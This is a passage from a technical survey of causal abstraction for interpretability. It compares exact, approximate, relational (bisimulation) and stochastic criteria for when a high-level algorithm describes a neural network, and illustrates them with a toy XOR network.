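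The hidden state of the XOR network can also be described by p = h1 − h2 and q = h2. On all four inputs, p equals a OR b and q equals a AND b. The output is 1 if p − q is at least 0.5, which agrees with the OR/AND model for all four combinations of p and q in {0, 1}. In these coordinates, O no longer has to group h1 = 1 with h1 = 2. On the input (1, 0), p = 1 and q = 0. Setting q to 1 while holding p fixed changes both units, because h1 = p + q, and gives the hidden state (2, 1), which the input (1, 1) also produces. Setting h2 to 1 while holding h1 fixed would instead give (1, 1), which no input produces.

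Unrestricted alignment maps can provably match almost any network to almost any algorithm, but even they can't match the network here to the one-sided model, because two inputs that share a hidden state still share it after any change of coordinates.

Distributed abstractions also bear on the conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, offer what they consider counterexamples. In one, two units store two concepts along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the units. The abstraction isn't constructive, because the state map doesn't split into one piece per unit. But the example doesn't refute the conjecture as stated, because the abstraction isn't strong in the original sense either. Fixing one unit leaves a slanted line of high-level states, which doesn't match any intervention on a single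 concept. Setting one concept without changing the other would require shifting both units by amounts that depend on their current values, and the original definition only allows setting units to constants.

Lorenz and Tull, writing a few months later, still treat the conjecture as unanswered. Their version of strong abstraction allows any kind of low-level intervention and does not derive ω from τ. They find that restricting the low-level interventions to setting variables is equivalent to finding a partition of the variables into groups. This is what the conjecture would suggest, but it doesn't prove the conjecture because the definitions differ in other ways too.

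Englberger and Dhami also consider three concepts stored along three directions in the plane of two units. The values of any two concepts determine the third, so no invertible alignment map can give each concept a coordinate that we can set independently.

### Upward and downward abstractions

Lorenz and Tull reorganise these definitions using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. They call a question that one can use a model to answer a "query", and distinguish abstractions by the direction in which queries are translated.

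An upward abstraction translates specific low-level interventions into high-level ones, as ω does. For example, "set h1 to 1" and "set h1 to 2" both become "set O to 1". Exact transformations work this way. A downward abstraction starts from the high-level model and leaves the value unspecified, so "set O to some value" becomes "set h1 to some value". The models must agree whatever low-level value is chosen. Both kinds require surjective state maps, and both can be chained, so if an algorithm abstracts a circuit that abstracts a network, the algorithm abstracts the network.

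Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstractions are downward abstractions for queries about setting variables, provided the inputs of the two models correspond. Every downward abstraction also yields an upward one once we fill in the values. The downward form rules out translating interventions case by case. Once O corresponds to h1, the test includes every value h1 can take, and τ alone determines what each value means.

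This version of constructive abstraction is more lenient than Beckers and Halpern's in one respect. It tests only interventions that set whole groups of variables, so variables outside every group may affect the output. For example, the model y = a XOR b passes when the hidden units are left out of the groups.

### A criterion for each component

Two models can give the same answers to all these queries and have different connections. Suppose the XOR network had a weak direct connection from a to the output score, so that z = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1·a, and let τ determine the high-level output by comparing z with 0.5. The added term does not move z across the threshold in any of the six settings, so the OR/AND model is still a constructive abstraction. But its equation for y uses only O and N, while the network computes z from h1, h2 and a.

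Lorenz and Tull propose a stronger criterion, mechanism-level abstraction, that rules this out. Each high-level variable's equation must correspond to a part of the network that computes that variable's group from the groups of its direct causes. These parts must agree with the equations under τ and together reproduce the network's wiring.

Whether a constructive abstraction meets this criterion depends only on the network's wiring and the choice of groups. For a high-level variable X, let α(X) contain the members of X's group and every other low-level variable that can reach the group without passing through the groups of X's direct causes. In a deterministic model, such as a neural network, the condition is that α(X) contains no member of another variable's group. The leaky network fails because a is in α(y).

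When components can be random, the sets α(X) must not overlap at all. Suppose W affects Z, Z affects both X and Y, and the high-level model leaves out Z. The high-level equations for X and Y then each need their own copy of Z. If Z is random, these copies may disagree, whereas deterministic copies always agree. Putting Z into W's group avoids the problem. The election model also meets this stricter condition.

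Lorenz and Tull show that this stricter version of the criterion can be stated in terms of the components and how they fit together, without mentioning interventions. A researcher could therefore refute a claim by finding one component that doesn't match. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice would meet the stricter criterion.

Englberger and Dhami's closely related definition also matches each high-level component with a combination of low-level ones. They work out which causal diagrams can result. An abstraction can merge variables, and it can delete a variable unless that variable directly affects two or more others. They claim that their definition is equivalent to agreement on every distribution that results from setting groups of variables.

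Lorenz and Tull found an error in a result behind this claim. The result says that a model's components can be combined in only one way into a process from one set of variables to another, if each component appears at most once. But if X affects Y, we can either compute Y from a given value of X or discard that value, generate X afresh and compute Y from the new value. Once the error is repaired, the definition describes the version of mechanism-level abstractions that allows randomness. It therefore excludes some constructive abstractions, such as those that leave out a shared step like Z.

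### When τ merges states that have different effects

The OR/AND model failed at h1 = 5 and h2 = 1 because τ sends (2, 1) and (5, 1) to the same high-level state, although the network gives them different outputs. More generally, suppose two low-level interventions i and j have the same translation. The high-level model makes the same prediction for both, so an exact abstraction requires

τ(M_L(u, i)) = τ(M_L(u, j))

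for every context u. Beckers and Halpern give the same warning about adding variables together when different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

Calories can fail in the same way as total cholesterol. The formula in *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives 360 calories for either 90 grams of carbohydrate or 40 grams of fat. If the two affect body mass index differently, no equation based on calories alone can give the correct effect for both, however much data we have.

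One response is to require consistency only for a chosen set of queries, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* does, so that a high-level model can be correct for some queries but not others. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), also by Xia and Bareinboim, relates this kind of consistency to constructive abstraction through substitute models, which give the same distributions as the original models for every counterfactual query. This kind of consistency depends on the distributions a model gives, not on the particular equations that produce them.

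We could instead make τ finer. The calorie model could keep carbohydrate and fat as separate variables, and O could have an extra value for large activations. That repairs the fit but produces a different model, and the original claim is still wrong.

Englberger and Dhami describe a case where merging is harmless even though the merged states have different effects. They define a second kind of abstraction, which merges states that respond in the same way to their causes. In their version of the election, voters in a group may lean for or against the proposal to different degrees. But if the advertisements change only how likely each total is, and not which voters make up a given total, then

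P(votes | ads) = P(votes | total) · P(total | ads)

and the total records everything about the votes that depends on the advertisements. Total cholesterol would have worked as a variable if every diet had produced the same mix of LDL and HDL at a given total. The average effect of a given total would then have been the same for every diet. But to calculate an average like this, we need a probability distribution over the merged states, which τ-abstraction was designed to do without.

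## Approximate abstraction with probabilities

High-level models in science usually fit only roughly. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a climate model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from data in 2016. The low-level variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at points across the equatorial Pacific, and the winds affect the temperatures. The high-level model has a variable C for the wind pattern and a variable E for the temperature pattern. One value of E corresponds to El Niño. The model's predictions about E are informative but not always right. A single wrong prediction makes such a model fail under the definitions in the previous section, so Beckers and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number that measures how wrong the predictions are.

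### From equal distributions to a distance

Approximate abstraction with probabilities starts from an exact definition for models that have a probability distribution over contexts. A high-level model H is a probabilistic τ-abstraction of a low-level model L if τ is surjective and the consistency condition holds with ω derived from τ, so that the two distributions are equal under every allowed intervention. This definition covers only one distribution over contexts, so a convenient choice of distribution can still hide a difference between the models.

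To measure how large a failure is, we need a distance d between high-level states. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d to the researcher, because people care about different errors. A researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it zero weight. For a network that outputs one bit, a simple choice is d = 0 if two states agree on every variable and d = 1 otherwise.

The distance between the models is then

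d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of max over i of Σ_u P_L(u) · d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) )

To calculate it, we fix an intervention i and a context u. We run the network and translate the result, then run the high-level model on the translated context and intervention, and measure how far apart the two states are. We average this distance over contexts and take the largest average over all interventions. The minimum is over functions τ_U that match low-level contexts with high-level ones and carry P_L to P_H. H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L if the resulting distance is at most α. In the climate example, α limits the average error in E under the wind pattern that makes this error largest.

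An average can hide a few large errors among many small ones. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a variant that replaces the average with the probability, over contexts, that the error is at least β. The score is again the worst result across interventions.

They also state that the distance is zero exactly when H is a probabilistic τ-abstraction. A distance of zero does guarantee equal distributions, but the model "y is a coin toss, whatever a is" is a counterexample to the converse. As we saw, it satisfies the consistency condition if b is a fair coin, even though flipping a always flips the network's output. In any one context, the model's output stays the same when a changes, so the model is wrong for one of the two settings of a, whichever τ_U we choose. The average errors for a = 0 and a = 1 therefore add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. The distance is a stricter test than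 comparing distributions because it compares the models one context at a time.

### When one high-level intervention has many realisations

Someone could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A worst-case criterion counts this case, even though nobody heats a room that way. Often we know something about how an intervention works, such as that the heater has a fan that circulates the air.

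Beckers and colleagues represent this knowledge with an intervention distribution, P_I(i | j), the probability that someone who performs the high-level intervention j does so through the low-level intervention i. This probability must be positive for every i that translates to j and zero for every other i. The distance now averages over the low-level interventions that translate to j as well as over contexts, and the maximum is over high-level interventions only.

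*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) builds the same idea into its definition of a transformation between models. Each high-level variable comes with a rule for measuring it and an "intervention kernel", a distribution over low-level ways of setting it. If everyone who changed total cholesterol used a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the kernel would contain only those diets and the error could be small. The error would be larger if the kernel allowed any diet.

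Rischel and Weichwald's error measure mixes the outcomes of all the realisations into one distribution and then compares it with the high-level prediction, so opposite errors can cancel. This cannot happen with the measure of Beckers and colleagues, which computes the error of each realisation before averaging.

Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also avoids the need to choose a distance between states. We can explain it with a guessing game in which a fair coin decides whether an outcome comes from the real system or from the model, and a player who sees the intervention and the outcome guesses which. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin. The distance is the square root of this divergence and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The error of a transformation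 is the largest such distance over all high-level interventions.

They object to a hand-picked distance because choosing one requires deciding how much the high-level variables matter before knowing whether those variables are any good. But their own measure ignores how far apart two values are. If E were a temperature, a model that was always wrong by a tenth of a degree could score as badly as one that was always wrong by five degrees.

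### The OR/AND model with output probabilities

The probabilistic XOR network returns P(y = 1) = σ(2(h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5)). The OR/AND model returns P(y = 1) = 0.731 when O = 1 and N = 0, and 0.269 otherwise. As before, O = 1 if h1 is at least 1, and N = 1 if h2 is at least 1. We let h1 take the values 0, 1 and 2, and h2 the values 0 and 1.

| h1 | h2 | Occurs without intervention? | Network's P(y = 1) | O | N | Model's P(y = 1) | Gap |
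|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.731 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0.269 | 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 0.953 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.047 | 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0.007 | 0 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.262 |

The OR/AND model fits every ordinary run exactly but is wrong in all three states that only an intervention can produce. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) defines separate observational and interventional errors. Under these definitions, the model's observational error is zero and its interventional error is positive.

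The gap in each row is also the average distance as Beckers and colleagues define it. If both models use the same random number to draw y, their values of y differ exactly when that number falls between their two probabilities. No other way of matching contexts gives a smaller average distance, so the distance between the models is 0.262.

Averaging over contexts matters when we set only one hidden unit. If we set h2 to 1 and the four inputs are equally likely, the gap is 0.262 on the input (0, 0), 0.222 on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and zero on (1, 1), for an average of 0.176. If we treat the output probability itself as the output variable, we can also apply the variant for large errors. Under this intervention, the chance of an error of at least 0.2 is 3/4, and the chance of one of at least 0.25 is 1/4.

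In every row, both probabilities lie on the same side of 0.5, so thresholding the outputs gives perfect agreement, as it did for these same six settings in the previous section. Thresholding at 0.5 can hide a gap of almost 0.5. Some methods avoid this by comparing whole distributions. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining multimodal classifiers in ordinary language, trains for causal abstraction by penalising differences between the two models' output distributions after an intervention.

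We can carry out the high-level intervention that sets O to 1 and N to 0 by setting h1 to either 1 or 2, and the resulting output depends on how often we use each value.

| How we choose h1 | Chance that h1 = 2 | Network's average P(y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| As on random inputs with O = 1 and N = 0 | 0 | 0.731 |
| As on random inputs with O = 1 | 1/3 | 0.805 |
| Both values equally often | 1/2 | 0.842 |
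| Always 2 | 1 | 0.953 |

(The definition of an intervention distribution rules out probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, but we can get as close to them as we like.)

Each of the first three choices has reasonable arguments in its favour. With the 1/3 chance in the second row, the average error is 0.074 for this intervention and 0.148 for setting both O and N to 1. The overall score stays at 0.262, because setting O to 0 and N to 1 has only one realisation. But if O means "a or b" and N means "a and b", that intervention describes a contradiction, and a researcher might leave it off the list. The score then drops to 0.148. If the researcher also chooses realisations that match the ordinary runs, the score drops nearly to zero, even though the network and the model haven't changed.

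The two ways of averaging can also give different results here. Suppose we change the model's prediction for O = 1 and N = 0 to 0.805. With the 1/3 chance, Rischel and Weichwald's error for this intervention is zero, while the average distance is 0.098, because the prediction is too high for h1 = 1 and too low for h1 = 2. The changed model no longer fits the ordinary runs.

No choice of probabilities would make the OR/AND model exact, since it has to give one prediction for both 0.731 and 0.953. The smallest worst-case error is 0.111, which we get by predicting 0.842, halfway between them, and making a similar compromise for O = N = 1. This is less than half the previous score of 0.262, but the model would be wrong by 0.111 on three of the four ordinary inputs, where it used to be exact.

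Replacing O with a variable that has three values, one for each value of h1, makes all six rows match, provided the output probability depends on that variable in the same way as in the network. But the variable is no longer the OR of the inputs, and the new model is just the hidden layer with its units renamed. If h1 could take any non-negative value, the variable would need infinitely many values.

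A graded score also does not show which of two algorithms the network runs. Suppose the count model uses the state map from the previous section, which reads C from both hidden units, and returns 0.731 when C = 1 and 0.269 otherwise. It then makes the same predictions as the OR/AND model in all six rows, so its errors are the same. Their predictions differ at larger activations. At h1 = 5 and h2 = 1, the network returns 0.993, while the count model predicts 0.731 (an error of 0.262) and the OR/AND model predicts 0.269 (an error of 0.724).

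### Errors in a chain of abstractions

Researchers often simplify a network in stages, for example first to a circuit and then to an algorithm. If each stage introduces a small error, whether the total error is also small depends on how we measure it.

Rischel and Weichwald show that when a model is simplified in two steps, the overall Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, can exceed the sum of the steps' divergences. In their example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect the temperature of a room. The first step removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes the influence of the other. When both are at setting 100, the steps have divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52, more than twice the sum. The original model gives a 39% chance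 of a temperature above the lowest value, and the final model gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases in which both steps have arbitrarily small divergences and the overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37, which is less than their sum. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the error of a composite transformation is always at most the sum of the errors of its parts. The proof requires the distance to satisfy the triangle inequality and never to increase when two distributions are processed in the same way.

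The distance that Beckers and colleagues use doesn't always have the latter property, so for them the order of the steps matters. If H is an exact abstraction of L and we then replace H with a model within α of it, the result is within α of L. But if we first replace L with a model within α of it and then abstract exactly, the total error can be as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between the states involved. State maps with thresholds can stretch distances a lot. Suppose rounding the XOR network's weights changes h1 from 1 to 0.99. The rule "O = 1 if h1 is at least 1" then changes O from 1 to 0, so a low-level difference of 0.01 becomes a high-level difference of 1.

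Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, define a Causal Abstraction Error that, in their experiments, averages over sampled interventions instead of taking the worst. They prove that the error across a chain of models is at most the sum of the errors at each step if the distance is total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) and the interventions sampled at each level match those at the next. Averaging makes the matching condition necessary. For example, an intermediate model might be wrong about the network under only one of a thousand equally likely interventions, so that its average error is at most 0.001. A coarser model might agree with it perfectly but have only one intervention, corresponding to the one the intermediate model gets wrong. The coarser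 model would then be wrong about the network under its only intervention.

### Averages, worst cases and tolerances

A high-level model can achieve a low abstraction error by leaving out almost everything. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) consider a high-level model in which smoking affects cancer. If its cancer probabilities are wrong by eight percentage points for both smokers and non-smokers, its abstraction error is about 0.077. A model with a single variable that has only one possible value has zero error, because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. They therefore add a penalty for lost information, based on how well the original distribution can be reconstructed from the abstract one by spreading probability evenly over the merged states.

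Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, concede that an even spread of probability may be physically meaningless. For the XOR network, it would make h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 equally likely whenever O = 1, although h1 = 1 is twice as common on random inputs. The paper also uses the worst case over interventions by default but allows a mean or a weighted average.

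Using the worst case instead of the average can change whether an abstraction counts as valid. Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty metrics on simulated systems with known explanations and settled on two thresholds. A valid abstraction should score at most 0.10, and an invalid one at least 0.15. Under these thresholds, the result for the OR/AND model depends on how we weight the six hidden states.

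| Weighting of the hidden states | Error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worst state counts | 0.262 | invalid |
| All six states equally | 0.118 | between the thresholds |
| h1 and h2 taken from two independent random inputs | 0.086 | valid |
| Ordinary runs only | 0 | valid |

Interchange intervention accuracy, the score that interpretability researchers use most, is also an average.

One can estimate an average from a sample, whereas finding the worst case may require trying every possibility. Averages can still miss rare errors. Méloux and colleagues tested a transformer that ranks the tokens in a sequence against an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. The number of interventions they needed to detect the error was proportional to the length of the sequence, and therefore to the rarity of the error, but did not otherwise depend on the size of the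 network. In another of their experiments, an intermediate variable could take four values, but only two occurred naturally. A wrong model differed from the right one only at a value that never occurred naturally, so no number of ordinary runs could have revealed the difference, but interventions that set the variable to all four values did.

The average error also depends on the input distribution. When we set h2 to 1 in the XOR network, the OR/AND model's average error is 0.176 for uniform inputs, 0.262 if every input is (0, 0) and zero if every input is (1, 1). Felekis and colleagues guard against changes in this distribution by averaging the error over interventions for each input distribution, then taking the worst case over all distributions close to the observed one. Beckers and colleagues instead average over contexts and take the worst case over interventions, so a model can do well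 on one measure and badly on the other.

A claim of approximate abstraction has to include a number, whichever measure a researcher uses. Beckers and colleagues work with models that have finitely many states, so distances have a maximum, and any high-level model compatible with τ is an approximate abstraction for a large enough α. They also prove that, when the state map is constructive and the models are deterministic, the network's equations can always be changed to make the high-level model an exact abstraction of the altered network. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the change. "The network approximately implements OR/AND" therefore rules nothing out unless the researcher specifies α, the distance, the interventions and their weights.

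It also matters when researchers set the tolerance. If a researcher commits to a worst-case tolerance of 0.1 and then measures 0.262, the claim is refuted. A tolerance of 0.3 chosen after that measurement only describes the result, since the researcher could have chosen 0.6 after measuring 0.5. Méloux and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing how the metrics scored on their benchmark, so good results on that benchmark partly reflect this choice. For a network outside the benchmark, the same thresholds are fixed in advance, so the network can fail to meet them.

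## Relations in place of functions: bisimulation and stochastic maps

Every criterion so far relies on a state map that gives each network state exactly one high-level state. A relation is looser because it is a set of pairs of low-level and high-level states, and the same state can appear in several pairs. Computer scientists who verify programs and communication protocols have compared systems using relations for decades. Their systems change state over time, so their criteria mostly concern transitions. A feed-forward network can be treated as such a system, with each layer as one step.

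### Merging states in a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Suppose we merge some states into blocks and want to describe only the movement between blocks. We can do this from every starting state if any two states in the same block have the same probability of moving into each block. This condition, known as lumpability, is function-based because it concerns the function that sends each state to its block.

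Take a chain with states A, B1 and B2. From A it always moves to B1. From either B1 or B2, it moves to A with probability 0.4 and to B2 with probability 0.6. We can merge B1 and B2 into a block B, which moves to A with probability 0.4.

Now change B2's probability of moving to A to 0.6. The probability of moving from B to A becomes

0.4·w + 0.6·(1 − w)

where w is the chance that the chain is in B1, given that it is in B. This is no longer a fixed number. It is 0.4 on the first step after entering B and 0.6 on every later step. In the long run, the chain spends equal time in B1 and B2, so we could use the average, 0.5. The resulting two-state model gets the share of time spent in A right (one third), but the true probability of leaving B is never 0.5.

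One way to keep the merged block is to make a weaker claim about it. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals that bound the transition probabilities of all the states in a block. Here, the probability of moving from B to A would lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and could vary from step to step. The true probability of returning to A within two steps of entering B is 0.76, but the interval model implies only that it lies between 0.64 and 0.84.

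Another way is to give the high-level model memory, as *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) does by letting the next high-level state depend on the last two. This restores an exact fit in our chain, because the chain is in B1 if it has just come from A and in B2 otherwise. But the memory then encodes the distinction between B1 and B2 that we tried to drop.

### Bisimulation and couplings

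Larsen and Skou turned the same condition into a relation between states in 1989. *On Coinductive Equivalences for Higher-Order Probabilistic Functional Programs* (2013) states their definition for chains whose transitions carry labels, such as the name of an action. An equivalence relation R, which sorts the states into classes, is a probabilistic bisimulation if, whenever R relates s to t,

P(s, ℓ, E) = P(t, ℓ, E)

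for every label ℓ and every class E. With a single label, this is lumpability.

To compare a network with a separate model, we need a version for relations that pair states of one system with states of another. Deng and Du (2011), in *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation*, show that several proposed versions are equivalent. Let Δ be the distribution over next states from s, and Θ the distribution over next states from t. The two distributions match if there is a coupling, a joint distribution w over pairs of next states, such that

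Σ_t′ w(s′, t′) = Δ(s′)

Σ_s′ w(s′, t′) = Θ(t′)

w(s′, t′) > 0 only if R relates s′ to t′.

We can picture Δ as piles of sand and Θ as holes. A coupling is a plan that moves all the sand, fills every hole exactly and uses only the routes that R permits. If R is an equivalence relation, a coupling exists exactly when Δ and Θ give the same probability to each class. *A New Branching Bisimulation for Probabilistic Processes* (2026) still uses this definition.

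In the altered chain, B1 assigns probability 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, while B2 assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. If probability on A can be matched only with probability on A, and likewise for B, at most 0.4 can be matched in each. The remaining 0.2 cannot be matched, so B1 and B2 are not bisimilar.

That remainder also measures the size of the failure. Deng and Du connect couplings to the Kantorovich metric, which is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, needed to turn one distribution into another. If A and B are a distance of 1 apart, the metric here is 0.2. Bisimulation can therefore hold to a degree, much like the approximate abstractions of the previous section.

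### Why pairing everything with everything can pass

Finding a coupling does not by itself show that two systems are alike. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) points out that any two distributions have at least one coupling, the one that draws from each independently. This coupling always satisfies a relation that pairs every state with every state. Without labels or outputs, even the altered chain collapses into a single block that moves to itself with probability 1. The constant state map passed the test for exact transformations in much the same way.

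Other conditions have to exclude this relation. Under Deng and Du's definition, a state that can take an action cannot be bisimilar to one that can't. In *Kleene Algebra* (2025), a textbook that covers automata, paired states must have the same output. For decision processes, discussed below, paired states must have the same expected reward.

Suppose a lamp is on in state A and off in B1 and B2, and we require paired states to agree about the lamp. Deng and Du describe a procedure that starts with all pairs and removes the ones that fail. The first round removes the pairs of A with B1 and A with B2 because they disagree about the lamp. The next round compares the chances of moving from B1 and from B2 to a state with the lamp on. In the altered chain these chances are 0.4 and 0.6, so the procedure removes the pair of B1 with B2. In the original chain they are equal, so B1 and B2 remain paired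 however many rounds we run. The transition condition can only extend differences that the outputs, rewards or available actions have already created.

A single statement can refute a false claim that two states are bisimilar. Deng and Du define a logic for statements about what a system can do next and with what probability. They prove that two states are bisimilar exactly when the same statements are true of both, provided each state has finitely many possible transitions. In the altered chain, the statement "with probability 0.4 the lamp is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off" is true of B1 and false of B2.

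### A model that fits the XOR network only through a relation

No state map can recover the one-sided model's L and R from the XOR network's hidden layer, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a hidden state. To see whether a relation would work instead, let the model return 0.731 if L or R is 1 and 0.269 otherwise.

| Input | Network's (h1, h2) | Model's (L, R) | P(y = 1) in both |
|---|---|---|---|
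| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.269 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.731 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.731 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.269 |

We can define a relation by pairing the hidden state with the model state in each row. This relates the network's state (1, 0) to two model states, and the model's state (0, 0) to two network states. If we treat supplying an input as a labelled action, the relation is a bisimulation, since the same input always takes paired states to paired states, and paired states have the same output probability. The relation succeeds because the model's states (1, 0) and (0, 1) behave identically from then on.

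This bisimulation supports the claim that the model behaves like the network. But it does not reveal the error in claiming that the hidden layer computes L and R. That claim is false because the layer contains no record of which input was on.

The same limitation applies to deterministic automata in general. *Kleene Algebra* shows that two states are bisimilar exactly when they accept the same strings, so bisimilarity means having the same input-output behaviour. In one of the book's examples, two methods turn the same expression into automata with 14 and 5 states, and their starting states are bisimilar. For the same reason, the OR/AND and count models are bisimilar to the XOR network on its four inputs.

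We can make the test stricter by treating interventions as actions. Suppose the actions include "set L to 0". This changes the model's state (1, 0) to (0, 0), with output probability 0.269, but leaves (0, 1) unchanged, with output probability 0.731. Both states are partners of the same hidden state. Any change to the hidden layer that represents this action gives a single output probability, which cannot equal both values, so the one-sided model now fails. The list of actions matters here as much as the list of allowed interventions did for exact transformations.

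### When relations and functions agree

A Markov decision process adds actions and rewards to a Markov chain. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) describes a version of bisimulation that Givan and colleagues introduced for these processes in 2003. Related states must have the same expected reward and, for every action, the same probability of moving into each class of related states. For a robot that cleans dishes, we could merge situations that differ only in the wallpaper.

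The function that maps each state to its bisimulation class preserves rewards and transition probabilities, so it is a homomorphism. Within one decision process, a bisimulation and this function therefore contain the same information.

To compare two processes, we first merge bisimilar states in each. The processes are bisimilar if the merged versions differ only in the names of their states. A relation between two models is therefore equivalent to two functions, one from each model into a shared third model. If the high-level model has no two states that behave identically, merging leaves it unchanged, and the relation is a function from the low-level model to the high-level model.

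All three XOR candidates have redundant states in this sense. In the count model, C = 0 and C = 2 both give 0.269, as do O = N = 0 and O = N = 1 in the OR/AND model. After merging, all three candidates and the network, restricted to its four inputs, reduce to the same model. This model has one intermediate state for each output probability and contains no information about how the network computed it.

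Functions can also be more flexible than relations. Ravindran and Barto's homomorphisms for decision processes can rename actions differently in different states. In a symmetrical maze, "left" on one side can correspond to "right" on the other, so mirror-image positions can merge. Givan and colleagues' bisimulation compares the same action in both positions, so it may not merge them. Cipollone and colleagues consider both too limited, because they mainly capture symmetries and cases where some features of the state don't matter. Their framework includes both as special cases and still uses a function from low-level states to high-level ones.

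### Matching in one direction only

A simulation requires one system to match the other's moves, and a bisimulation requires this in both directions. Deng and Du allow a state to have several possible distributions for the same action, without assigning probabilities to these options. A relation is a probabilistic simulation if every option in a low-level state has a counterpart in each related high-level state, with a coupling between the two distributions. The relation is a bisimulation if its reverse is also a simulation.

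The high-level model can simulate the altered chain if its state B has two options, returning to A with probability 0.4 or returning with probability 0.6. B1 matches the first option and B2 the second, so the high-level model can match everything the chain does. The chain cannot match everything the high-level model does, because B1 cannot return to A with probability 0.6.

Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, explain that a simulation is enough to prove that a system never enters a dangerous state, because the model includes everything the system might do. But even if no controller works in the model, one might still work in the real system. They therefore construct approximate bisimulations, which they test on temperature control in a ten-room building.

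A simulation is weak evidence that a network implements a model. Adding transitions to the high-level model never breaks a simulation, so a model that allows every possible transition simulates any network with the same actions and outputs. If the model allows behavior that the network cannot produce, this counts against a bisimulation but not against a simulation.

### Stochastic maps

A stochastic map, or kernel, gives each low-level state a probability distribution over high-level states. Like a relation, it can match one low-level state with several high-level states, but it also specifies the probability of each.

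For the one-sided model, we could send the hidden state (1, 0) to L = 1 half the time and to R = 1 the other half. If we keep only the output and the three hidden states that inputs produce, this map satisfies both of Buchholz and colleagues' conditions for causal spaces. It fails if it also has to copy the inputs, because on the input (1, 0) the model always has L = 1, but the map gives R = 1 half the time. The relation passed because it only specifies which states may be paired, whereas the map has to reproduce the joint distribution of the inputs and the intermediate steps.

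Buchholz and colleagues also use stochastic maps to embed a small model in a larger one. Suppose the inputs a and b of the probabilistic XOR network are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we know only a and y and want to add b. The map copies a and y and draws b from its conditional distribution given a and y. For example, if a and y are both 1, then b is 0 with probability 0.731.

A version of the backward model, in which a and y are coin tosses and b is their effect, also passes, because the conditions test only the original variables and interventions on them. This model has the same joint distribution as the network and correctly predicts a and y when we intervene on either. It is wrong about what happens when we set b, which the conditions don't test.

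Combining an embedding with an abstraction can also produce an invalid transformation, even when each is valid on its own. In an example from Buchholz and colleagues, Y = X1 + X2 + noise. We can embed the model of X1 and Y in the full model, then abstract the full model by replacing X1 and X2 with their sum. The combination fails because setting X1 does not set the sum. Buchholz and colleagues prove that two transformations can always be chained if the first one applied is an abstraction. They also doubt that a single map should both merge and split variables, since it would be unclear what intervening on one of the low-level variables meant.

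### Sending high-level values back down

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, considers maps from the high-level model to the low-level one, which could help when a deterministic low-level model produces a probabilistic high-level model. For example, let X be a random whole number from 1 to 100, and let Y1 and Y2 both copy X. The high-level model replaces X with Z, which is 0 if X is at most 40 and 1 otherwise. When Z = 0, Y1 can be any whole number from 1 to 40, although X determines it completely. Y1 and Y2 are also always equal, which Z alone cannot explain. As in the altered chain, the merged states have different effects.

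Beckers suggests answering questions about the high-level model by translating them into the low-level one. This requires inversion distributions, written

P_I(x | z)

for the probability that the high-level value z is realised as the low-level value x. Here, Z = 0 is realised as each number from 1 to 40 with probability 1/40. We also need distributions that translate high-level interventions into low-level ones, like the intervention distributions in the previous section. "Set Z to 0" becomes "set X to 1, or 2, or any other number up to 40", and how X is distributed when nobody intervenes does not tell us how often someone would choose each value. Beckers cites Judea Pearl's conclusion that any method for giving precise answers about such either-or interventions rests on ad hoc metaphysical assumptions.

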